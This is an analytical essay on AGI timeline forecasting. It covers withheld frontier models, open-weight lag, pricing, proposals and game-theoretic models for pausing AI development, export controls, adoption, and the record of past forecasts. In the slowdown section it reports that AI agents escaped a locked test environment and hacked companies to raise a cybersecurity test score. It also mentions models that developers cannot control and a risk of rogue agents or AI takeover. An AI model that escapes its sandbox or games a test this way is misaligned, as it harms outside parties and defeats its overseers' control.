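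By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some staff thought the safety problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

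These are anonymous accounts of a debate, and neither company has announced a policy of keeping models internal. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

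The short wait for Fable 5 is therefore a poor guide to the length of the next one. Anthropic was able to release that model once it had safeguards against particular kinds of misuse by customers. Such safeguards help much less with a model that its own developers cannot reliably control, and nobody knows how long that problem would take to solve.

Some of the people Mills interviewed favour a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves but sell products based on them for business, science or mathematics. Something like this has already happened in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in the field. The proof is public, although people outside the company can't give the model their own problems. If the first AGI reached the public in this way, people would benefit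 from it for some time before its availability date.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A developer that keeps its best model to itself can't stop others from catching up. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and, with enough chips, run it without the developer's permission.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model. The gap may differ in other skills. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models if their developers tune them more closely to the tests.

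Open-weight models are probably even further behind the best internal models. If internal models are three months ahead of the closed models in Epoch AI's comparison, which is a guess, then open-weight models are nine to ten months behind the internal ones.

This matters most if a company never releases its AGI. In the invented case from the first section, the company finished its system in March 2028 and kept it from customers until January 2033. With a lag of nine to ten months, an open-weight system of the same ability would appear in December 2028 or January 2029. Withholding one company's model would then delay availability by less than a year rather than almost five years.

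There are several reasons to expect a longer delay. Open-weight developers can learn from the outputs of closed models, but not if those models stay internal. They also have less compute, and the gap, now less than a year, could grow if automated research speeds up the leaders. Their governments or investors might also object to publishing the weights of such a system. The published lag would not reveal a longer delay, because if the leading companies stopped releasing new models, open-weight models would soon appear to have caught up, however far ahead the internal models were.

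Anyone who downloads an expert-level system also needs the chips to run it. In the previous section's example, one copy would use 160 H100s. A government or a large company could manage that, but most of the people who download today's small models could not.

### What pricing does to the availability date

Pricing cannot directly change the capability date, because a system can meet the milestone before anyone sets a price. It does change the availability date, but how much depends on whose access counts. Anyone willing to buy credits could use Fable 5 from 9 June. People willing to pay at most $20 a month had access for two weeks, then lost it for at least five months.

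LEAP's definition requires only a commercial product, so a high price or a tight usage limit would not delay the milestone unless the panellists took it as a sign that the running cost exceeded five times the cost of human labour. That would be a mistake if the price was high because of scarcity. *When We Forecast AGI* notes that prices rise when demand exceeds supply. An AGI could cost $100 an hour to run but sell for $1,000 if there were too few chips to run more copies.

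The evidence for this direct effect is good but covers only short delays. Rationing has kept current models out of cheap plans for months, and the rapid fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues measured suggests most such delays will be temporary. There is no comparable evidence for a system that could replace its customers' employees. Its developer might earn more by using the system to compete with those customers than by selling them access.

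### What pricing does to revenue and compute

Prices also affect how much a company earns, and so how much compute it can buy. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* says that subscriptions and usage-based plans let customers "spend more as they find more value". That is plausible, but it does not show how much extra compute the plans pay for, and nobody appears to have measured the effect on AI progress.

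Anthropic's results allow a rough estimate. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million in the third quarter, when it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. If it had charged full price, kept every customer and spent the difference on compute, it would have had about 6 percent more. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example, having 6 percent more throughout brings a milestone forward by

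ln(1.06) ÷ ln(12) = 0.023 years, or about nine days.

Even pricing that doubled a company's compute would save only a little over three months by this formula. The formula leaves out the extra experiments that more chips would allow, which could add to the gain. But Anthropic seems limited more by chips than by money, so extra revenue might not buy much compute at first. Prices could matter more around 2028, when developers may need rapidly growing revenue to persuade lenders to finance another expansion. If so, prices would affect whether compute keeps growing quickly, which can move the date by a year or more.

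Serving AI to customers also uses chips that could run experiments. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a company can easily reassign chips. After it restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking ability, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell 59 percent within a week. About 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models.

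A company that stopped selling its best model could similarly move the chips that had served customers to research. If this doubled its compute for experiments, overall progress would be about 24 percent faster by Greenblatt's formula. Keeping a model internal could therefore delay the availability date while bringing the capability date forward. The company could keep this up only as long as investors or its other products paid for the chips.

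### What outsiders can observe

Restricted release has a larger effect on forecasts than on the technology. METR's November report drew on unreleased models, and forecasters who read it moved their dates one to three years earlier. If METR had not had access to those models, they would still have existed, but the same forecasters would presumably have kept their old dates through the end of November.

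Pricing can also mislead forecasters. The AI Futures Project uses the leading company's revenue as one of its three guides to when AI will automate coding. If a company withholds its strongest model, revenue reflects only the weaker ones and the forecast date is too late. A price rise or a move from flat plans to payment per token could raise revenue without any change in capability, making the forecast date too early. No one has published an estimate of how large either error has been.

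Voluntary disclosures fill part of the gap, but they are hard to compare. Anthropic says that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises, and Claude itself made some of the ratings. OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at tasks that researchers choose for them. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent between March and October, but the mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable ones. Neither company has to keep publishing these figures. OpenAI argues that it and its competitors should have to, and that the law should require them to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself.

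## How laws, company decisions and slow adoption change the date

The shortest forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. On that assumption, Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They also want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system share its developers' aims. If governments took this advice, the milestone might not arrive in 2027, but that would not make the forecast wrong.

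If one company pauses, it delays the capability date by only about the length of its lead over the next developer. Suppose the leading developer would reach the milestone in January 2028 and its closest rival in April. If the leader stops for a year, the rival reaches the milestone first, in April, and the delay is three months. A long delay requires every developer near the front to slow down, which probably takes a law or an agreement.

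### How likely a slowdown is

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week after the disclosure, staff at the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the statement and said it expected a need to pace development "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee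 Open Letter*).

Some companies have since slowed down a little. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September Altman said the company would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that this did not mean stopping (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*). He accepted that slowing down would have downsides (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). Dario Amodei called for a slowdown the same month, warning that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*). In a second essay, on 30 November, he said Anthropic had delayed some training (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails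 in new essay*).

These delays seem to have been short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, only weeks after Heath's report. Company leaders also set conditions for longer delays. In December Amodei backed a pause only if other countries could verify it and China took part (Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). He doubted that a pause would last, and preferred national regulation, export controls on chips and limits on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, not any one company, should set the pace.

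On 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Earlier that month he had said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). These voluntary commitments do not in themselves limit training, but they could matter later because most proposals for a slowdown need auditors who are already familiar with the companies.

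The AI Futures Project gives a long international slowdown a 5 to 20 percent chance, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A chance that small would delay the median date for AGI much less than the later percentiles. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to a slowdown that delays AGI by a decade. Their overall probability that AGI has arrived reaches 50 percent when their no-slowdown forecast reaches 62.5 percent, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the no-slowdown forecast rises by ten percentage points a year around that time, the median moves 15 months later. With a 5 percent chance of a slowdown, it moves about three months later.

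### Ways to slow development

A week after the employees' statement, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four options for American regulation. Its staff had worked them out in less than a week and called them tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause on training frontier models, in which the government could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Companies would keep their revenue. Their engineers could still find ways to run models more cheaply, and companies might stockpile training data for later.

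Under the second option, companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. An inspector can't easily tell safety research from other AI research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then have to share that work with its competitors.

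A third option is a minimum age for the models that companies use for AI research. If the models had to be at least nine months old, a company could not immediately use each new model to build the next. This rule would have a large effect if automated research turns out to be fast but little effect otherwise, so it may appeal to people who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly.

The group's preferred option, if regulators could run it well, is a cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps 1 percent a month. Companies could go faster whenever they showed that it was safe. But the estimates would be subjective, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

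A safety test before release delays the availability date but leaves a company free to use the model internally. A test before training can delay the capability date as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework with a mandatory test before release. The testing agency could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so the delay would last no longer than the deadline. OpenAI has proposed a stricter system, in which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before they push AI past each of a series of agreed limits (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not said where the limit should be or what would count as passing.

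Some opponents of early regulation think safety doesn't require a slowdown. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to build the ability to regulate while avoiding heavy rules for now, and argue that many safety measures would barely affect progress. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept the evidence that AI research is moving towards full automation, but question how much this will speed AI up. If the effect is small, there is less reason to slow down, and the 2027 forecasts are less likely to come true.

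### What a limit on research compute does to the date

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, makes it possible to estimate the delays. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the period between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, which takes 18 months at full speed. At any given level of capability,

pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^½

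The exponent is close to Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 0.45 for the research-compute elasticity. Research productivity rises tenfold over the period because models get better at research.

If a law halves research compute, the pace falls to 0.5^½, or 71 percent of what it was. If nothing else changes, a stretch that would have taken 18 months then takes 18 ÷ 0.71, or about 25 months. But Gan also assumes that companies keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. A company restricted to half its compute is then always six months behind in compute, so the law can't delay it by more than six months. With this growth included, the 18 months become about 22.

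The table extends the calculation to stricter limits. Gan assumes that companies normally spend half their compute on capabilities research, so the AI Futures Project's limit of 5 percent would cut that compute by 90 percent. The group expects the published safety research to contribute about as much to capabilities as another 5 percent of compute would, which makes the effective cut 80 percent.

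| Research compute allowed | Pace | Months to TED-AI, simple calculation | Months to TED-AI if compute doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 18 | 18 |
| Half | 71% | 25 | 22 |
| One-fifth | 45% | 40 | 28 |
| One-tenth | 32% | 57 | 33 |

Even a very strict limit therefore delays TED-AI by 10 to 15 months if the supply of chips keeps growing at this rate. In recent years, compute from chip sales has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the same limits would cause longer delays.

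A pause has a similar weakness. If all companies stop for the first 12 months, they restart with four times the compute and twice the research pace. The work then takes 11 months instead of 18, so a year's pause delays TED-AI by only about five months. Gan calculates that after a three-year pause, the leader would reach TED-AI in month 39.6, less than four months after restarting. These results assume that companies keep buying chips during the pause. The delay would be longer if investors lost interest.

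Better algorithms could also weaken a limit on compute. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown expects researchers to find and publish a learning method so efficient that it needs only modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. A third thought that tight restrictions on the chip supply might be enough on their own for a delay of 15 to 30 years. They disagree again about the elasticity, this time over a much wider range of compute than anyone has tested.

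### Competition with China

The usual argument against American restraint is that China would take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that Chinese developers were four to eight months behind American ones, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because they learn from American models and methods. The group also argues that American companies could not keep their models safe from Chinese government hackers, so a race might give China the same systems soon after the United States gets them.

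In Gan's calculation, the follower progresses through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it helps a lot when the gap is wide and less as the follower gets closer. A follower that starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from copying needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

If the leader never restarted, the model's rough estimate is that the follower would catch up after a year and then continue alone at 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace for the same date and capability. As its compute grew, the follower would reach TED-AI about four years after the leader stopped. A permanent American halt would therefore delay the first TED-AI by about two and a half years.

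Going slowly can provide more time than stopping. In Gan's model, a leader that uses 0.85 percent of its compute for capability research stays just ahead and reaches TED-AI in 47 months instead of 18. But by the end it has no lead left and no time to react to a surprise. All these figures depend on the 81 percent, which nobody has measured. Gan derived it from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lag and the catch-up time.

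Gan also casts doubt on the risk cap. The AI Futures Project prefers it partly because it would slow companies most near the end, when the danger is greatest. In Gan's simulation, slowing down at that point lets an unrestricted rival catch up. The cap lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the combined chance from 80 to 97 percent. A fixed limit on research compute does better because it spreads the delay over the whole period. With 5 percent of compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety, the combined chance is 41 percent.

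### Why an agreement would get harder to keep

Both countries could avoid the problem by pausing together. Gan's main conclusion is that an agreement to pause holds only while each country still has time to respond if the other secretly breaks it, and that this time shrinks during the pause.

In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0 from racing. Cheating is no better than pausing once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

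If the follower starts a secret project at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to overtake the leader, so inspectors have 12 months to find the project. Because both countries keep adding chips, a project that starts one year into the pause needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors must then work harder to keep the same 32 percent chance of finding it. After 18.9 months, the inspections cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

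| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | The agreement never starts |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | The agreement never starts |

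The direction of these effects is more believable than the dates. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration. The example also assumes that a country suffers a decisive loss if its rival overtakes it, even briefly. But in the same model, a follower that cheats from the first day still doesn't reach TED-AI before a leader that restarts on schedule after three years. If only the first country to reach TED-AI gains a decisive advantage, cheating is much less tempting than the example implies.

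AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, recommends a much longer agreement, called Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but delays AGI, in the sense of TED-AI, by only about five years. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

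A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months that both countries would keep the agreement in Gan's basic example. Plan A addresses the growing stock of chips by letting each side destroy the data centres the other has built since signing if the deal collapses. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this could involve kill switches under the rival's control, or sites in third countries. He thinks verification is feasible because about 99 percent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. If the threat of destruction were credible, it would largely remove the time limit in Gan's example. But each government would have to let its rival disable some of its most valuable infrastructure.

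A permanent ban would have to survive even longer. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the group prefers other options because a permanent ban would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the chance of a successful secret project would grow the longer it lasted.

### Export controls as a test of access

American export controls already limit some developers' compute, so they are a test of what happens when a capable company can't get enough chips. Chinese companies had avoided part of the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

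Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release represents the same amount of progress, that would halve Moonshot's pace. By Gan's square-root rule, losing three-quarters of its research compute would have the same effect. The estimate comes from a company with an interest in the policy, which is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

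Before the rule took effect, the lag was fairly small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. That is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity, and the lag behind withheld models is probably longer. If Moonshot now releases a major model every six months and is three months behind on release day, it is nine months behind just before the next release. With yearly releases, it would be 15 months behind. A lag that stayed at three months through 2027 would suggest that Chinese companies had found other chips or needed fewer than they thought.

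Controls on chips may matter less than controls on copying. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving the rate of copying lengthens it to 14.9. Both kinds of control delay China's access to AGI and give American companies more time in which they could slow down without losing the lead, but they don't directly delay the first AGI if an American company is going to build it.

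### Adoption after arrival

AGI could exist for years before it changes most people's work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), separate four processes: researchers invent better methods, companies build products with them, people start to use the products, and organisations change how they work to get the full benefit. Better AI can speed up the research without making organisations change much faster.

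Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they redesigned factories around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. A hospital needs evidence from real patients, which can take years to collect even with a more intelligent model. They therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, even if AI methods improve quickly.

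The figures for 2026 mostly fit this view. AI use at work is growing fast but unevenly. OpenAI's staff, for example, use its Codex agents much more than staff at other organisations do. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year before, which is at the low end of its range over the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*). If AI had doubled the speed of work that took up a tenth of all working hours, this alone would have raised output per hour by about 5 percent. Any gain from AI so far must be much smaller, unless something else was holding productivity back.

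The evidence on employment is less clear. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in occupations with little exposure. AI may be reducing openings for beginners in some countries, but it isn't yet replacing workers on a large scale.

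None of this rules out AGI in the next few years, because AI research depends little on adoption outside the AI companies. Kokotajlo complains that these companies are automating their own jobs first, and says it would be better for the world if they automated those last. A company can have thousands of agents write code and run experiments without waiting for hospitals, schools or regulators to change their procedures. This would barely affect productivity statistics for the whole economy, because the leading AI companies employ a tiny share of all workers.

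Slow adoption can still delay the capability date in two ways. Developers need customers' money to keep expanding their compute, especially from about 2028. If that money came in slowly, compute would grow more slowly, and an earlier slowdown would cause a longer delay. Developers may also need experience from real workplaces before their systems can surpass lawyers, doctors and engineers as well as programmers. If so, AI that automates AI research in 2027 might take years to become AGI, and the number of years would depend partly on how soon other professions adopted it.

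## How earlier forecasts have fared

Most of the dates in today's AGI forecasts are still ahead, so nobody can check them yet. But some of the dates that earlier generations of researchers predicted have passed. So have the dates for many recent forecasts of smaller steps, such as benchmark scores and company revenue.

### Forecasts from 1957 to 1988

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years. He was wrong, though RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) suggests that he may have been wrong only about the timing. In a 1957 lecture, he and Allen Newell had announced that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes how extreme their predictions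 were for the next ten years or so. They predicted, for example, that a computer would become world chess champion, which took forty years.

Darrach (1970) reported in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky of MIT expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. If the quotation is right, the period he forecast ended in 1978 without such a machine.

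Hans Moravec had a better method than Simon and Minsky because he extrapolated a trend in hardware, and they had no comparable measurement. In 1988 he forecast brain-level computers for 2010, but he later had to move the date to 2040.

Some early researchers were optimistic because they thought it would take only a few years to learn how people think, after which they could make a computer think the same way (Open Philanthropy, 2016). Today's developers train systems without that understanding, so they don't depend on this assumption, but they may be making others that prove just as wrong.

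These failures are weaker evidence against current forecasts than they look. Until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed will be wrong and every later one will remain untested, whether the reasoning behind it was good or bad. People also remember the most embarrassing quotations. Some came from sceptics, such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's remark in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, which soon stopped being true.

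Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala avoided some of this selection in a 2012 study of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those in predictions that had already failed. If people in 1960 and in 2010 both predict human-level AI in about twenty years, they are probably relying more on habit than on evidence.

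Experts' habit of predicting AGI in "twenty years" is a good reason to distrust a date given without an explanation. It doesn't imply that AGI is far away, because the habit can produce dates that are too late as well as too early. Many current forecasts also come with explicit inputs, which outsiders can check before the predicted date.

### How surveys of researchers moved

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers much the same question about high-level machine intelligence several times. In 2016, their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2061. That date moved only one year earlier in the 2022 survey, to 2060, but thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey, to 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved even further between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2164 to 2116.

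The obvious explanation for the change is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the surveys can't confirm this. The question's unusual format doesn't explain the change, because AI Impacts used the same mix of fixed years and fixed probabilities in both surveys.

A well-informed forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to move their date earlier next year, they have reason to move it now. When a year passes without AGI or any surprising news, the median should drift slightly later, since AGI can no longer arrive in that year. A shift of thirteen years earlier therefore means that researchers saw something they had thought unlikely.

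AI has since surprised researchers even more. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI solved one in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. By October, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

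Todd hadn't expected this either. He had given it a 7 percent chance by December 2027, partly because he thought finding a new idea might be much harder than answering difficult questions with known answers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

The researchers' mistake makes their late dates for AGI less convincing, but it doesn't justify moving those dates forward by the same 28 years. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. It may take years to find out whether a lawyer's advice or a manager's decision was right.

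### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and subject experts about AI and other possible threats to humanity. They finished forecasting in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Their inputs produced the late dates for transformative AI in the earlier comparison with Epoch AI's model.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart on the questions resolved so far. That is roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would rank at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

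However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Predicting more of the same is hard to beat in those cases. We can infer much less about AI from the rules' success, because "no change" has been a terrible forecast of almost any AI test score.

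The tournament scores give little reason to trust one group's inputs more than the other's.

### Predictions for 2025

Epoch AI examined a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. The AI Digest, a newsletter and website, ran the survey and found most respondents through its own readers. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90 percent expected it by 2040, while the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys expected it much later.

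Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close:

| Benchmark | Score in the original survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
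| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it appears, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24 percent around the time of the survey. Forecasters who knew about that result had to predict a further rise of only 16 points, rather than the full 38.

The respondents' forecasts for Cybench were too low, partly because they thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores that might attract scrutiny. Their SWE-bench forecasts were too high. Many expected scores to rise quickly to the benchmark's ceiling because developers compete on it openly, but progress slowed before then.

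The respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65 percent for models' ability to act on their own, but only 30 percent for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. For the weapons rating, forecasters had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but OpenAI's threshold also covered helping people with little training to make known ones.

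The survey respondents' largest error was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also predicted that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

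By contrast, respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2 percent, and the actual figure was about 0.6 percent.

### LEAP and the surprise of 2026

Members of the LEAP panel forecast some of the same subjects less accurately than the AI Digest's respondents did. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, published his own forecasts alongside the results in October 2026, so readers can see where they were wrong.

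Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, again well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. AI scored 53 percent by the end of 2025.

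Todd did better on METR's time horizon at 80 percent success. AI had almost reached the panel's year-end forecast by early May, while Todd's forecast of six hours, with a likely range of five to nine, seemed on track in October. The panel's error on AI's use at work was smaller. Most members thought AI would assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent.

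Superforecasters were also too cautious about revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year. He now thinks that could be too high, although the outcome may still fall within his range.

Todd blames two errors in particular. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he wasn't sure this would last, so he often forecast a rate between the new trend and the old one. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when early on they may double with each step. A score that rises from 2 to 4 percent in one step may later rise from 10 to 20 percent in another, while adding the same two points would predict only 12 percent. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and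 that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

In his comparison, superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic, followed by AI experts, who also underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The ranking is informative, but all the forecasts cover the same 18 months. The same improvements in training methods also raised scores on several tests at once, so missing five benchmarks for that reason is closer to one mistake than to five.

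Ajeya Cotra's experience suggests that even skilled forecasters can underestimate AI progress. She came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest's survey. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the 50 percent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her prediction already felt much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

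Forecasters have erred in both directions. In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought very fast progress might bring the 50 percent time horizon to eight hours by August. That August, he wrote that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without the large jumps he had considered possible. Bullish forecasts looked exaggerated at that point, but a year later forecasts of the same kind looked too cautious.

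### Company leaders' missed dates

Todd's rule of thumb is that when the leaders of AI companies say something will happen in six months, it will take six to eighteen. Even a proportionally small error can put a prominent predicted date in the wrong year.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website from AI Forecast Ledger, lists three such misses for 2025. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code, Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. By mid-August 2026 the site had settled five of its twelve forecasts and listed four as misses: these three and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's older claim about the end of radiologists. The only success was the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

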